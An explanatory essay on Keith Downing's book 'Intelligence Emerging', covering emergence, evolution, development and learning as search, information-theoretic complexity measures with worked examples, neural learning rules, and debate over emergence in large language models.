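# Keith Downing's "Intelligence Emerging" (2015): evolution, development and learning as search

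## The book, its author and its readers

Keith L. Downing's *Intelligence Emerging* (MIT Press, 2015) is a monograph on how intelligence arises in brains and in computer models of brains. It has 475 pages plus front matter. Downing is a professor of artificial intelligence at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim. The claim that intelligence is an emergent phenomenon is common in popular and academic science, and Downing tries to work out what it means for real and artificial neural networks.

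Downing uses "emergence" to mean the formation of global patterns from solely local interactions. Starlings in a flock, for example, steer by their nearest neighbours, and the flock takes shape without any bird holding a plan of it. Many scientists suppose that thought emerges from neurons in roughly the same way, though the publisher, in its description of the book, fairly calls this claim "widespread (if often vague)".

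Going by that description, Downing's answer is that neural networks adapt on three timescales (evolution, development from the embryo, and learning during life), and that this adaptability underlies the emergence of cognition. To understand how, he uses two ideas from traditional artificial intelligence, search and representation.

Search means generating and testing candidate solutions in a space of possibilities, whether or not anyone directs it. In evolution, mutation produces variants of an animal without any aim, and survival and breeding test them. Representation is the form in which a candidate is encoded, such as a genome or a pattern of connection strengths. It affects the search because it determines which candidates are a small change apart. Suppose one genome specifies every leg of a many-legged animal separately, while another holds an instruction to build a segment with two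 legs and repeat it twenty times. A single mutation can add a segment to the second animal, but the first would need several mutations at once.

### Networks, evolution in a computer, and artificial life

An artificial neural network (ANN) is a program made of simple connected units, whose behaviour depends on adjustable connection strengths called weights. For example, a toy robot might have two light sensors and two wheels, with the left sensor connected to the right wheel and the right sensor to the left wheel. If both weights are positive, more light makes a wheel turn faster, so a lamp on the left speeds up the right wheel and the robot turns towards the lamp. If both weights are negative, the robot turns away.

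Setting two weights by hand is easy, but setting thousands that way is impractical. One alternative is an evolutionary algorithm (EA), a program that improves a population of candidate solutions by repeated variation, selection and inheritance. For the robot, one might start with a hundred random sets of weights, let each drive the robot for a minute, and score it by how near the robot ends up to the lamp. The program keeps the better half, copies them with small random changes, and repeats the trial. The outline of NTNU's *Subsymbolic Artificial Intelligence (SSAI)*, a course that Downing taught, describes this procedure as "stochastic parallel search through complex fitness landscapes". The search is stochastic because it depends partly on chance, and parallel because many candidates run side by side. The fitness landscape is a way of picturing the problem as a map on which each point is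 a possible set of weights and the height of the ground is its score.

Artificial life (ALife) is the study of life-like processes by building them, usually as many simple interacting parts in a computer. A typical program simulates a flock of starlings by moving each bird according to the positions of its neighbours. ALife researchers mostly avoided the subject of intelligence. Downing (2004), in *Artificial Life and Natural Intelligence*, gave some reasons: the subject is philosophically murky, artificial intelligence researchers had already embarrassed themselves with big promises about it, and a brain looks like the kind of central controller that ALife researchers try to do without. He replied that the brain itself has no central controller. If intelligence comes from billions of neurons acting on one another, it is a proper subject for artificial life. He developed this idea into a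 book eleven years later.

The book is meant to encourage Bio-AI, the subfield of artificial intelligence that borrows its methods from biology, mainly from evolution and the brain. The lamp-seeking robot with evolved weights is a very small example.

### Symbols and search

In 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of artificial intelligence, named the field's older account of the mind the physical symbol system hypothesis. A physical symbol system is a machine that stores symbols as physical patterns, joins them into expressions and turns those expressions into new ones. A simple example is a medical program that holds "the patient has a fever" and "fever suggests infection", and derives "suspect an infection". Newell and Simon proposed that such a system has everything general intelligence requires, and that no other kind of system does. On that view, neurons are close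 to an implementation detail, and one could study the program without them.

Downing thought Newell and Simon's symbol-based theory was a poor guide to brains. In the 2004 paper he called the analogy between the brain and a conventional computer "wrong, and, unfortunately, very misleading". He was criticizing the comparison with a computer that has a central processor and did not name Newell and Simon, but the complaint also applies to their theory, which starts with symbols already in place and doesn't explain how a mass of neurons came to have them.

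Downing rates the symbolic tradition much more highly as engineering. In his lecture *Gradient Expectations*, Downing (2024) went through Google DeepMind's best-known systems and noted that most of them combine old-fashioned symbolic methods with neural networks. AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go, uses a network to judge positions and a search tree to look ahead.

The second half of Newell and Simon's paper is about search. They argued that symbol systems solve problems by generating candidate expressions and modifying them until one passes the test. Downing is much closer to them on this point than the disagreement over computers suggests. His second chapter is titled "Search: The Core of AI", and the book's main idea is to extend search and representation to genomes and synapses, which are not symbols in Newell and Simon's sense.

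### How Downing came to write it

Downing began in symbolic AI. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2012) lists a mathematics degree from Bucknell University in 1983 and a doctorate in computer science from the University of Oregon in 1990. His thesis was about programs that evaluate and explain circulatory systems. His own list, *Keith Downing's Main Publications*, places it under "Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence" with the rest of his work on reasoning programs from 1987 to 1993. He then moved into environmental modelling at SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, where he wrote about the effects of oil spills at the ice edge in the Barents Sea. He worked on simulated ecosystems from 1997 and turned to neuroscience some years later.

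Downing's *Development and the Baldwin Effect* (2004) is the paper closest to the book's argument. The Baldwin effect is the idea that learning can speed up evolution even though animals do not inherit what their parents learned. Downing described two phases. First, animals born close to having a useful behaviour learn the rest of it and outbreed those born too far from it to learn it. Later, chance mutations make the behaviour innate, and animals that no longer need to spend time learning it gain the advantage.

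Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan had shown the effect in a simple simulation whose task is to match a hidden string of twenty 0s and 1s. Only a complete match scores, so evolution alone faces about a million strings and gets no hint of being close. Learning changes this. An individual may leave some positions open and fill them by guessing, round after round, and it scores higher the sooner it succeeds. If $W$ positions are open and all the others are right, the chance of a match within $G$ rounds is

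$$p = 1 - (1 - 0.5^{W})^{G}$$

With 1,000 rounds, $p$ is about 62% when ten positions are open and about 0.1% when all twenty are. Individuals with some positions already correct and the rest open now do better than those with every position open, which gives the landscape a slope to climb.

Downing's program, TRIDAP, added growth. Its genome encodes a starting string and the rules of a small Turing machine, an elementary computer that runs along the string, overwriting symbols or inserting new ones, until the string reaches full length. Learning starts only then. Selection determines how much of the genome encodes the string and how much encodes the rules. A genome that spells out nearly the whole string is a blueprint, and one that relies mostly on the rules is a recipe. Development ought to hinder the second phase, because it is hard to encode a learned change in a recipe. Yet in some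 of Downing's runs evolution made no progress without development, and on random and partly regular targets evolution produced a mix of blueprint and recipe.

This is suggestive, though a learner that guesses bits is far simpler than a brain. Downing also acknowledged that combining all three kinds of adaptation had been the best approach for few problems, and that the most promising methods that grow networks from a genome lagged well behind less biological ways of evolving them. He kept pursuing combined systems because he thought they might be one of the few realistic ways to understand intelligence.

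At NTNU, Downing led a group on self-organizing systems. On its web page, in *The Emergence of Intelligence*, he described where he wanted to take the idea, and called systems shaped by evolution, development and learning "tri-adaptive". He held that ANNs are the best medium for human-like behaviour, but that engineers can lay out tens of thousands of units only in an ad hoc way, so something like evolution has to find the layout. This search takes a lot of computing time because every candidate must develop and learn in simulation before it can be scored. At one minute per simulated life, a population of 1,000 over 100 generations would occupy a single processor for 69 days.

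His other line of work before the book was prediction. In *Predictive Models in the Brain*, a review published in *Connection Science* in 2009, Downing (2008) compared models of five brain systems and sorted them by whether their predictions were procedural or declarative. Procedural prediction lies in the action itself. A baseball outfielder, for example, can run to where the ball will land without having any representation of that spot. Downing placed this kind in the cerebellum and basal ganglia. Declarative prediction is explicit, as when lightning brings thunder to mind before the sound arrives, and he assigned it to the hippocampus, the neocortex and the loop between cortex and thalamus.

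In *Neural Predictive Mechanisms and Their Role in Cognitive Incrementalism*, Downing (2012) called it naive to argue that skill in moving simply grows into common sense and then reasoning, though this would suit a theory of emergence. A golfer cannot consciously access what her body has learned about a swing, and she might have to watch herself on video to guess at it. He thought a more likely link between movement and reasoning lay in the hippocampus, where the machinery that anticipates the next place on a familiar route may also help form concepts. He offered this as a possibility for neuroscience to check.

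NTNU's staff page, *Keith L. Downing*, also lists a 2014 article in the Norwegian daily *Aftenposten*, "Vi blir neppe robotenes slaver" ("We will hardly become the robots' slaves").

### The twelve chapters

The publisher's description divides *Intelligence Emerging* into introductory, intermediate and advanced chapters, and the chapter titles in a library record fit that division well. The first five chapters each introduce one concept. Chapter 1 covers emergence, which the book aims to explain. Chapters 2 and 3 cover search and representation, the concepts used to explain it, and chapters 4 and 5 present the two technologies, evolutionary algorithms and neural networks.

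The next five chapters combine these ideas. "Knowledge Representation in Neural Networks" addresses a difficulty that symbolic AI does not have. A symbolic program stores a fact as an expression one can point to, whereas a network may spread it over many weights. A companion chapter covers search and representation in evolutionary algorithms. The book then turns to biology with "Evolution and Development of the Brain", followed by two chapters on learning, one on tuning synapses (the connections between neurons) and one on trial and error. By the end of chapter 10, the book has covered all three timescales.

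Two advanced chapters close the book. "Evolving Artificial Neural Networks" combines the technologies of chapters 4 and 5, using evolution to search for networks. "Recognizing Emergent Intelligence" uses information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and signals, to measure emergence in neural systems. The order makes sense because readers need to understand the mechanisms first, but without some such measure, the word "emergent" would remain as vague as it was at the start.

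### A second book, and the readers of the first

Downing's next book, *Gradient Expectations* (MIT Press, 2023), is about prediction in brains and neural networks. On a slide in the 2024 lecture, Downing presented the two books as two styles of search. He labelled the 2015 style emergence, which combines random generation of candidates with "ruthless testing", and the 2023 style prediction, which lets a system generate intelligent candidates in the first place.

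The shift also addresses an old objection of his. On the group's page he had complained that backpropagation, the standard way to train a network by tracing its errors back through the weights, needs a teacher with the right answers, and that animals and robots rarely have one. A system that predicts what happens next doesn't need a teacher, because it can check its prediction a moment later. Downing (2025) made this point in *Prediction in Natural and Artificial Intelligence* about large language models, which are trained to predict the next word, and said that intelligent behaviour had emerged from this training. He still regarded backpropagation as biologically implausible, and acknowledged that prediction may not be the basis of all intelligence.

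There is little evidence of how readers received *Intelligence Emerging*, and no review in a scholarly journal has been found. The philosopher Andy Clark and the roboticist Josh Bongard both praised Downing's second book, but in promotional endorsements. A stored copy of the Goodreads page for *Intelligence Emerging* shows twelve ratings, averaging about 4.2 out of 5, and two short comments. Because so few people rated the book, and they chose to do so, the average does not show its standing among researchers. Both commenters liked the balance between technical detail and readability. One added in 2019 that the book is not really popular science, and the other wrote in 2021 that the text was "potentially somewhat outdated".

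## What emergence means and how to measure it

Downing defines emergence as global patterns arising from solely local interactions. Two examples from his 2014 lectures at NTNU show that this definition takes some care to apply.

Termites build tall mounds without a plan or a leader. A termite leaves scent on the balls of dirt it carries, and it tends to drop them where the scent is strongest. The first balls land at random. Where a few happen to fall close together, the scent is slightly stronger, so more termites drop their balls there and a pillar begins to rise. McLennan (1999), in *Lecture Notes, Week 10*, explains the nest with little more than random flight, this dropping rule and the diffusion of scent. The nest fits the definition of emergence, provided that "local interactions" include indirect ones, in which one termite changes the ground and another later responds to the change.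 Biologists call this stigmergy.

The ant example comes from Herbert Simon, who described an ant taking a twisting path across a beach as it turns to avoid pebbles. The path technically fits the definition too, since it is a large pattern made of turns that each respond to the nearest obstacle, but its complexity comes from the beach. On a smooth table the ant would walk more or less straight, whereas termites that follow the scent rule would build pillars even on a smooth floor.

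Downing took such cases as a warning that observers may see intelligence that is not there. Someone who sees the ant's track but not the pebbles may credit the ant with a clever plan. To guard against this mistake, an observer can ask how much of any impressive behaviour would remain in simpler surroundings.

He also pointed out that it is hard to work backwards from a desired global pattern to the local rules that would produce it. For example, each lamp in a row might switch on or off every second depending on its own state and that of three neighbours on either side. Seven lamps have 128 possible on-off combinations, so there are $2^{128}$ possible rules, or more than $10^{38}$. A computer can quickly show what any one rule does. But if the aim is for the whole row to settle on whichever state most lamps started in, finding a rule that comes close takes a search, and evolution is one way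 to do it.

### Weak and strong emergence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* (2002) traces the philosophical use of the word to George Henry Lewes in 1875 and calls it "a notorious philosophical term of art". Much of the trouble comes from using the word for two different ideas.

A pattern is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their interactions, even if nobody can predict it without running the whole process. The termite mound is an example. A strongly emergent property would not follow even from complete knowledge of the parts and the laws that govern them, so a further law would have to connect the parts to the property.

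Downing's argument requires only weak emergence. Everything an artificial neural network does follows from its weights, its inputs and its update rules. If intelligence were strongly emergent, a perfect simulation of the neurons might still lack it, and evolving networks in a computer would be a poor way to study it.

Consciousness is a harder case. In 2004 Downing adopted a theory from *A Universe of Consciousness* (2000), by the neuroscientists Gerald Edelman and Giulio Tononi, who place consciousness in a shifting, tightly connected group of neurons. In *The Complex Link Between Neuroanatomy and Consciousness*, Ascoli (2000) admired their book but complained that they didn't explain why a particular brain state should go with the sensation of red. He discussed this alongside the philosopher David Chalmers's view that science will have to accept such links as fundamental laws. That would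 make consciousness strongly emergent, but an account of intelligent behaviour can leave the matter open.

### Entropy and mutual information

Long before the book's last chapter took up the measurement of emergence, Downing had set out several measures in the 2004 paper, all of them built on entropy. The entropy $H$ of a system is the average uncertainty about its state, in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

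Here $p(x)$ is the probability of state $x$. A neuron that is on half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. One that is on a tenth of the time has about 0.47 bits, because guessing "off" is usually right, and one that never changes has zero entropy. For a group of neurons, $x$ is the joint state of all of them.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the state of one part reduces the uncertainty about another:

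$$MI(A,B) = H(A) + H(B) - H(A,B)$$

Two neurons that are each on half the time have 1 bit of entropy each. If they are independent, they have four equally likely joint states and a joint entropy of 2 bits, so their mutual information is $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$ bits. If they always agree, they have only two joint states and a joint entropy of 1 bit, so their mutual information is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ bit.

Ascoli saw an advantage in applying this to brains because no outside observer has to interpret the signals. The calculation concerns only how parts of the brain depend on one another. This partly addresses Downing's worry about the observer's role, but someone still has to decide what counts as a part and what counts as a state.

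### Neural complexity, with four neurons

Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1994), in *A measure for brain complexity*, wanted a number for something they saw in the brains of higher vertebrates, where specialised areas differ from one another and yet work together. Their measure, neural complexity, compares every subset of a system with everything outside it. For each subset size $k$, one averages the mutual information between the subsets and their surroundings, and then adds the averages up to half the system's size:

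$$C_N(S) = \sum_{k=1}^{n/2} \left\langle MI(s_j^k,\; S - s_j^k) \right\rangle_j$$

In this formula $s_j^k$ is the $j$th subset with $k$ neurons, and the angle brackets mean an average over all subsets of that size.

Suppose four neurons, A, B, C and D, are each on half the time. Then $k$ runs from 1 to 2, so we compare each neuron with the other three, and each pair with the remaining pair.

If all four are independent, no part carries information about any other. Every term is 0, so $C_N = 0$.

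If all four always agree, any group of them is either all on or all off, so its entropy is 1 bit whatever its size. Every comparison gives $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. Both averages are 1, and $C_N = 2$.

Now let A always agree with B, and C with D, while the two pairs are independent of each other. The whole system has four equally likely states, or 2 bits. A single neuron has 1 bit and the other three together have 2, so the first average is $1 + 2 - 2 = 1$. The pairs give different results depending on where the cut falls:

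- AB against CD: $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$
- AC against BD: $2 + 2 - 2 = 2$
- AD against BC: $2 + 2 - 2 = 2$

Their average is $4/3$, and $C_N = 1 + 4/3 \approx 2.33$.

Independent neurons vary a lot but don't depend on one another, while neurons in lockstep are completely dependent and have only two states between them. The paired system has some variety and some dependence, and it scores highest of the three. *Generalized decomposition of multivariate information* describes this result as an inverted U, with complexity low at both extremes and highest in between. With four neurons, the lockstep system scores only slightly below the paired one, but the gap grows with the number of neurons. Twenty neurons in lockstep score 10, while ten independent pairs score about 37.6.

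That is also a problem for the measure, because the systems that score high here consist of pieces that never interact. *A probabilistic study of neural complexity* (Buzzi and Zambotti, 2009) showed that this is a general property. With a slightly different scaling, the complexity of two unrelated systems is exactly the sum of their separate complexities. Two people in different rooms who know nothing of each other would therefore form a system more complex than either person alone.

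A connected system can score higher, though. Suppose C copies A, and D is on exactly when A and B differ. Each neuron again shares 1 bit with the other three, and the three pairings now give 2, 1 and 2, so $C_N = 1 + 5/3 \approx 2.67$. However the system is split in half, the two halves share information. Neither A nor B alone gives any clue to D, but together they determine it. Information theorists call this kind of joint dependence synergy.

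A disconnected system can also score well on $C_N$, so a second measure is needed. The cluster index from the 2004 paper is suitable. It divides the dependence inside a group by the group's mutual information with everything outside. In the system of two independent pairs, A and B share 1 bit with each other and nothing with C and D, so the ratio is 1 divided by 0, which shows that the pair is separate from the rest of the system.

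Tononi and colleagues later adopted a measure called Φ (phi). *Consciousness and complexity* explains that Φ uses effective information instead of mutual information. Researchers measure effective information by disturbing one part of the system and observing how the rest responds. The disturbance matters because two neurons may be correlated without affecting each other, if a third drives them both.

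### Old brains and familiar patterns

Downing reported in 2004 that mature brains have the highest neural complexity, young brains less, and old brains the least. He wrote that in young brains many neurons change state together, but each region has a small repertoire, while in old brains the regions behave almost independently. He likened the young brain to a solid, the mature one to a liquid and the old one to a gas. In the liquid state, patterns move about while keeping much of their shape, and he thought they looked alive.

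He credited the ranking to Edelman and Tononi's book, whose results on these measures came from computer simulations, according to Ascoli. A model network with weak connections will score low whether or not it is labeled "old". Showing that real brains follow the same order would require recordings from people of different ages.

Such recordings are hard to use. For twenty neurons, the formula requires averaging over more than 600,000 subsets, and there are about a million joint states, most of which may never appear in a recording. Researchers therefore use samples and corrections, as in *Neuronal avalanche dynamics and functional connectivity elucidate information propagation in vitro*, a study of neurons in culture. Measures of this kind also tend to assume that a signal's statistics stay constant over time. *Complexity of Multi-Dimensional Spontaneous EEG Decreases during Propofol Induced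 General Anaesthesia* cites that assumption as a limit on what they can show about real brains. The study found that the complexity of brain recordings fell under an anaesthetic, which suggests that complexity in a broad sense does reflect something real, but this is not evidence for or against Downing's ranking by age.

Matching complexity, $C_M$, concerns a network's response to its surroundings. If $P$ is the layer that receives sensory input, then

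$$C_M(S,P) = C_N(S) - C_N(S-P) - C_N^E(S,P)$$

The measure is the complexity of the whole system minus both the complexity of the part behind the sensory layer and the complexity at the boundary between that part and the sensory layer. It reflects how much the input changes correlations deeper in the system.

Downing cited a 1996 experiment in which Tononi, Sporns and Edelman trained artificial networks on sample patterns. $C_M$ was above zero for new patterns similar to the samples and below zero for unfamiliar ones. He reasoned that a familiar pattern sets off associations throughout the network, while an unfamiliar one may activate the first layers strongly and then die out because it has nothing to connect with. He also suggested that $C_M$ measures what a stimulus means to the observer.

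That goes well beyond familiarity. Wallpaper would score high in a network trained on it, and a fire alarm might score badly the first time an animal heard one, even though it matters a great deal. A more modest reading is that matching shows how well a network's connections suit its usual surroundings. *Sleep-Dependent Synaptic Down-Selection (II)* describes a well-matched brain as one in which a film of natural scenes triggers many different patterns across many areas, while the noise on an untuned television does not.

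### Does "emergent" explain anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, objected in a 2007 essay that people offer "emergence" as an explanation when it explains nothing. *Emergence spirals what Yudkowsky gets wrong*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his complaint that after this answer "the phenomenon is still a mystery". Yudkowsky suggested deleting the word to see whether any meaning is lost. "Intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" becomes "intelligence is a product of neurons firing", with no obvious loss of meaning.

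He is right about that sentence, but the termite story passes his test. The scent rule and the diffusion of scent explain the pillars, and one can check that explanation by changing the rule and seeing whether pillars still form. "Emergent" is therefore a fair label for this kind of explanation.

Measures also make claims about emergence testable. Yaeger (2010), in *Evolutionary Selection of Network Structure and Function*, describes earlier experiments with Polyworld, a simulated world whose agents have evolving neural networks for brains. Neural complexity could easily have stayed flat, but it rose over evolutionary time, and it grew during the periods when the agents' behaviour was adapting to their world.

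Tolle, Luppi and colleagues (2026) have stronger evidence because they intervened in both directions. They measured how far reservoir computers, a type of neural network with internal feedback, were more than the sum of their parts. Optimizing the networks for accurate prediction increased this emergence, and optimizing them for emergence improved their predictions. But a high emergence score does not explain how a network gets its answers, so Downing still has to supply a mechanism for each ability he calls emergent.

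### Large language models

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, accept that emergence has no agreed definition, but they require at least a shorter, higher-level description of the system that still predicts what it does. For example, engineers can predict the flow of water from its pressure and bulk motion without following individual molecules. This requirement is stricter than Downing's definition, under which local interactions only need to form a pattern.

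AI researchers have often used "emergence" more loosely, for abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. In one example Krakauer and colleagues discuss, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Other researchers found that some such jumps turn into smooth improvement under a more gradual scoring method. Krakauer and colleagues argue that even real jumps don't establish emergence. A program that lacks its final loop fails completely until someone adds it, and nobody would call the sudden success emergent. To establish emergence, one has to look inside the network for a new and simpler organization that accounts for the ability.

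One candidate for emergence is a network trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, which formed an internal representation of the board without being given one. But another study described that representation as a large bag of rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues thought the evidence that the network relied on it was weak.

They also distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence. A pocket calculator is very capable, but it cannot adapt its method for square roots to another problem. They define intelligence as solving a broad range of problems with a few compact ideas that carry over by analogy, as physicists did when they applied the inverse square law to gravity, electrostatics and sound. They concluded in September 2025 that language models had shown emergent capability at best. Models have become much more capable since, but that alone would not answer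 their question, which is how a model reaches its results. The question is a fair challenge to Downing, who said in 2025 that intelligent behaviour had emerged from training on next-word prediction.

One of their contrasts seems too sharp. They point out that a one-sentence instruction can reorganize activity in a person's brain within minutes, whereas a monkey needs long training, and they say that nobody has shown anything similar in a language model. But elsewhere in the paper they mention that larger models are better at using examples in a prompt, which also requires no retraining.

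Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish "knowledge-out" from "knowledge-in" emergence, which is directly relevant to the book. Knowledge-out emergence occurs in physics and chemistry, where many simple parts following simple rules produce complex structure. Brains and language models show knowledge-in emergence because they absorb structure from a complicated world. Krakauer and colleagues count flocks as knowledge-in too, since evolution shaped the rules each bird follows.

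This casts doubt on the word "solely" in Downing's definition. While a brain is running, each neuron responds only to local signals. But natural selection acts on whole animals, and their success or failure determines which local rules survive. Krakauer and colleagues would hardly call a behaviour emergent if extensive training had programmed it in, and one could say the same of a behaviour that selection had rewarded for a million years. Downing could answer that selection rewards the result but not any particular way of achieving it, so nobody specified the organization inside the brain. This is a good defence of calling the organization emergent, but it works less well for the behaviour itself.

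## Evolution, development and learning as search in the brain

Downing treats adaptation as search on several timescales at once. This connects natural selection, which acts on whole animals, with the local signals between neurons.

Downing's argument has three premises: adaptation is search, the representation determines which designs the search can reach, and the searches are nested. A genome guides the growth of a brain, the brain learns, and whether the genome gets copied depends on the animal's success.

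In the lecture slides *Evolving Neural Networks*, Downing calls evolution phylogenetic, development ontogenetic and learning epigenetic. (Biologists mostly use "epigenetic" for changes in gene activity that don't change the DNA sequence.) In the 2024 lecture, Downing added thinking as a fourth level and noted that search on one timescale both supports and constrains search on the others. For example, a dog's genome produces a nose and a brain that make smells easy to learn, but no training will teach the dog to tell red from green by colour.

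Nesting is useful because evolution is slow. As *Evolution Within the Body* points out, natural selection can only fit animals to past environments. Learning lets them adapt to some of what has changed since. In slides for their textbook on bio-inspired AI, Floreano and Mattiussi report that evolved controllers that could learn coped when two landmarks moved, while controllers with genetically fixed behaviour did not.

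Downing's 2004 paper and his lecture slides from 2015 deal with the same biology as chapters 8 to 10 of the book.

### Spare copies of genes

A random mutation in a gene an animal needs is more likely to harm the animal than to help it. Suppose a useful new version of a gene is two mutations away, and the first mutation breaks the gene. An animal with only one copy dies after the first mutation, so its line never acquires the second. But if an earlier accident has duplicated the gene, the original keeps working while the copy changes. Downing called this "protective fitness cover". Many copies decay, but this does the animal little harm.

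His example is the homeobox, a sequence of 180 DNA base pairs that occurs in genes controlling the body's layout. Hydras, fruit flies, chickens and humans all have similar sequences. Copying errors duplicated the homeobox many times, and the DNA around the copies then diverged. Several of these genes help form the hindbrain, which Downing described as the most primitive region of the brain.

Genes that control other genes also affect how far the search can move in one step. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, describe an experiment in which a change to the regulation of eye development gave fruit flies fairly complete eye-like structures on their wings. The change reused a routine already in the genome, so a small genetic change produced a large change in the body. An eye on a wing probably doesn't help a fly, so even when a good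 representation makes big changes easy to reach, selection still has to separate the useful ones from the rest.

### Growing and wiring a brain

An embryo's nervous system begins in a layer of cells that could all become neuron precursors. Small random differences lead a few cells to start developing into precursors first, and these send out chemical signals that stop their neighbours from becoming precursors too. The precursors end up separated from one another, although no cell contains a plan of their positions.

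The precursors gather and divide near the centre. New neurons then migrate outwards along the fibres of supporting cells called radial glia. Later neurons pass earlier ones, so the brain forms from the inside out. Small changes in timing can alter the number and thickness of its layers. Since genes often control this timing, a small mutation can have a large effect on the anatomy.

Each neuron also grows an axon, the long fibre that carries its output. Chemicals, some diffusing between cells and others fixed to cell surfaces, attract or repel the growing axon. They guide it to the right region and to suitable targets, but competition determines the finer connections.

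Axons wither without growth factors called neurotrophins. In Downing's account, a developing target neuron releases more neurotrophin when it is less active. Suppose each axon adds one unit of activity and needs two units of neurotrophin, and the target releases twelve units minus its activity. With eight axons, the target releases four units, which is enough for only two axons, so some wither. With two axons, it releases ten units, which is enough for five, so more grow. The system balances at four axons. If a mutation doubled the activity each axon adds, the system would balance at three, without a second mutation to correct the number.

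The idea that neurons depend on a limited supply of survival factors from their targets is well established. Chao, in *Anatomy, Development, Evolution of the Brain*, presents it as the classic hypothesis, in which a signal travels back from the target and keeps the neuron alive. In experiments on chick embryos, extra nerve growth factor rescued neurons that would otherwise have died, which supports the hypothesis. The link with activity is more complicated. Downing wrote that in the mature brain, active targets release neurotrophins, and only recently active axons take them up.

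He suggested that this competition could also explain maps in the visual cortex, where neighbouring neurons respond to lines at similar angles. His preliminary simulations of neurotrophin competition produced such maps. But several other models of competition produce them too, so his simulations show only that the mechanism could work.

### Learning from coincidence

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them gets stronger. Downing (2015), in *Emergent Intelligence via Synaptic Tuning*, writes the simplest version as

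$$\Delta w = \lambda u v$$

where $w$ is the strength of the connection, $u$ and $v$ are the activity of the sending and receiving neurons, and $\lambda$ is the learning rate.

Downing's 2004 paper gives the example of a basketball player who dribbles to the right when the nearest defender moves to the defender's own right. The defender shifts weight onto the left leg just before moving. A neuron called Move responds to the defender's movement, one called Shift responds to the weight shift, and one called Dribble starts the player's dribble.

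Suppose Dribble fires when its input reaches 1. Move's connection to Dribble has strength 1 and Shift's has strength 0.2, so at first only Move can start the dribble. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and an active neuron counts as 1, Shift's connection grows by 0.1 each time the three neurons fire together. After eight plays, Shift's connection reaches 1, and the player can react to the weight shift without waiting for the movement.

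This is possible because the NMDA receptor, a protein on the receiving neuron, opens its calcium channel only if the sending neuron has released its chemical transmitter and the receiving neuron is already firing. The calcium then starts the reactions that strengthen the connection. In the example, Move makes Dribble fire, which lets the receptors at Shift's connection open.

Real learning of this kind is slower and depends more on timing. Downing's slides show a connection strengthening if the sending neuron fires up to about 40 milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakening if it fires just after. One pair of spikes changes the strength by at most about 0.4% of its maximum, so going from zero to full strength would take at least 250 pairs. A defender might also shift weight a fifth of a second before moving, which is too early for the connection to strengthen unless something keeps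 Shift active in the meantime. Downing's 2012 paper describes a model of the hippocampus in which looping connections do this.

Hebb's rule has another problem. Stronger connections cause more firing, which makes them stronger still. In the example, Move's connection would have grown from 1 to 1.8 with nothing to stop it. One remedy is Oja's rule, which for positive weights is

$$\Delta w = \lambda v(u - vw)$$

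With one steady input of 1 and an output equal to $w$, $w$ stops growing when it reaches 1. With several inputs, the rule limits the combined strength of the connections, so one grows stronger at the expense of others.

Competition can also change which neurons control a target. In one of Downing's examples, a small group of neurons drives a target while a larger group happens to fire at nearly the same time. The larger group's connections strengthen until it can make the target fire without the small group's help, and earlier than before. The small group now fires too late, so its connections weaken.

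### Learning from reward

Coincidence does not distinguish a good shot from a bad one. For that the player needs trial and error.

In 2004 Downing explained this kind of learning with serotonin. When a player makes a free throw, the success causes emotional arousal, and neurons in the limbic system release serotonin across much of the brain. At axon endings that have just been active, the enzyme adenylyl cyclase detects the combination of recent firing and serotonin. Those endings then release transmitter for longer in future, which makes the successful motor neurons more likely to work together again. Downing shows the same chemistry in *Introduction to Artificial Neural Networks (ANNs)*.

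The chemistry is real, but researchers worked it out largely in the sea slug *Aplysia*, where serotonin strengthens a defensive reflex after a shock. The standard explanation of reward learning in mammals centres on dopamine instead, and on the difference between the reward an animal expected and what it got. Downing uses this explanation in the 2024 lecture. The prediction error is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

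Here $r$ is the reward, $V(s)$ is the future reward expected in the old situation, $V(s')$ is the future reward expected in the new one, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards.

Suppose a basket is worth 1 and a miss 0, with no further reward expected after the shot. A player who scores half the time expects 0.5, so a basket gives an error of $+0.5$ and a miss gives $-0.5$. For a player who scores 90% of the time, a basket gives $+0.1$ and a miss gives $-0.9$. The better player therefore learns little from another basket. The serotonin account includes no comparison between the outcome and what the player expected.

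A free throw also spends about a second in the air. According to Downing's 2012 paper, a synapse is most ready to change about 100 milliseconds after it was active, so the basket comes well after that peak. His answer was that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, learn to predict rewards from earlier and earlier cues. Once the way the ball feels as it leaves the hand reliably predicts a basket, that feeling can trigger the learning signal immediately. The player's stance can then become an even earlier cue through the same process.

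In *The Role of the Anterior Cingulate Cortex in Prediction Error and Signaling Surprise*, Alexander and Brown (2017) note that researchers have linked prediction errors to signals in many parts of the brain, including the sensory and prefrontal cortex. Serotonin probably also contributes to reward learning, but its role is disputed.

Replacing serotonin with dopamine does little to weaken Downing's larger argument. In his 2025 slides, he combines the two kinds of learning by letting the reward error control the size and direction of a Hebbian change. Each synapse then needs only its own activity and a chemical signal from outside. That signal reaches a wide area, so the learning is "local" only in the sense that termites responding to scent act locally.

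### Loops, and why engineers avoided them

In 2004 Downing described two anatomical hallmarks of higher intelligence: connections that converge from many regions and connections that loop back. For instance, signals from sight, hearing and touch pass through several stages to the hippocampus, and other connections run in the opposite direction. These connections could explain how the sound of barking brings a particular dog to mind.

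In *Surfing Uncertainty*, Andy Clark quotes the AI pioneer Patrick Winston's description of the brain's architecture as "all mixed up", with information flowing up, down and sideways. Clark thinks prediction explains much of this. In the version of this idea on Downing's 2024 slides, higher layers send predictions down, and lower layers subtract them from the incoming signal and pass only the errors up.

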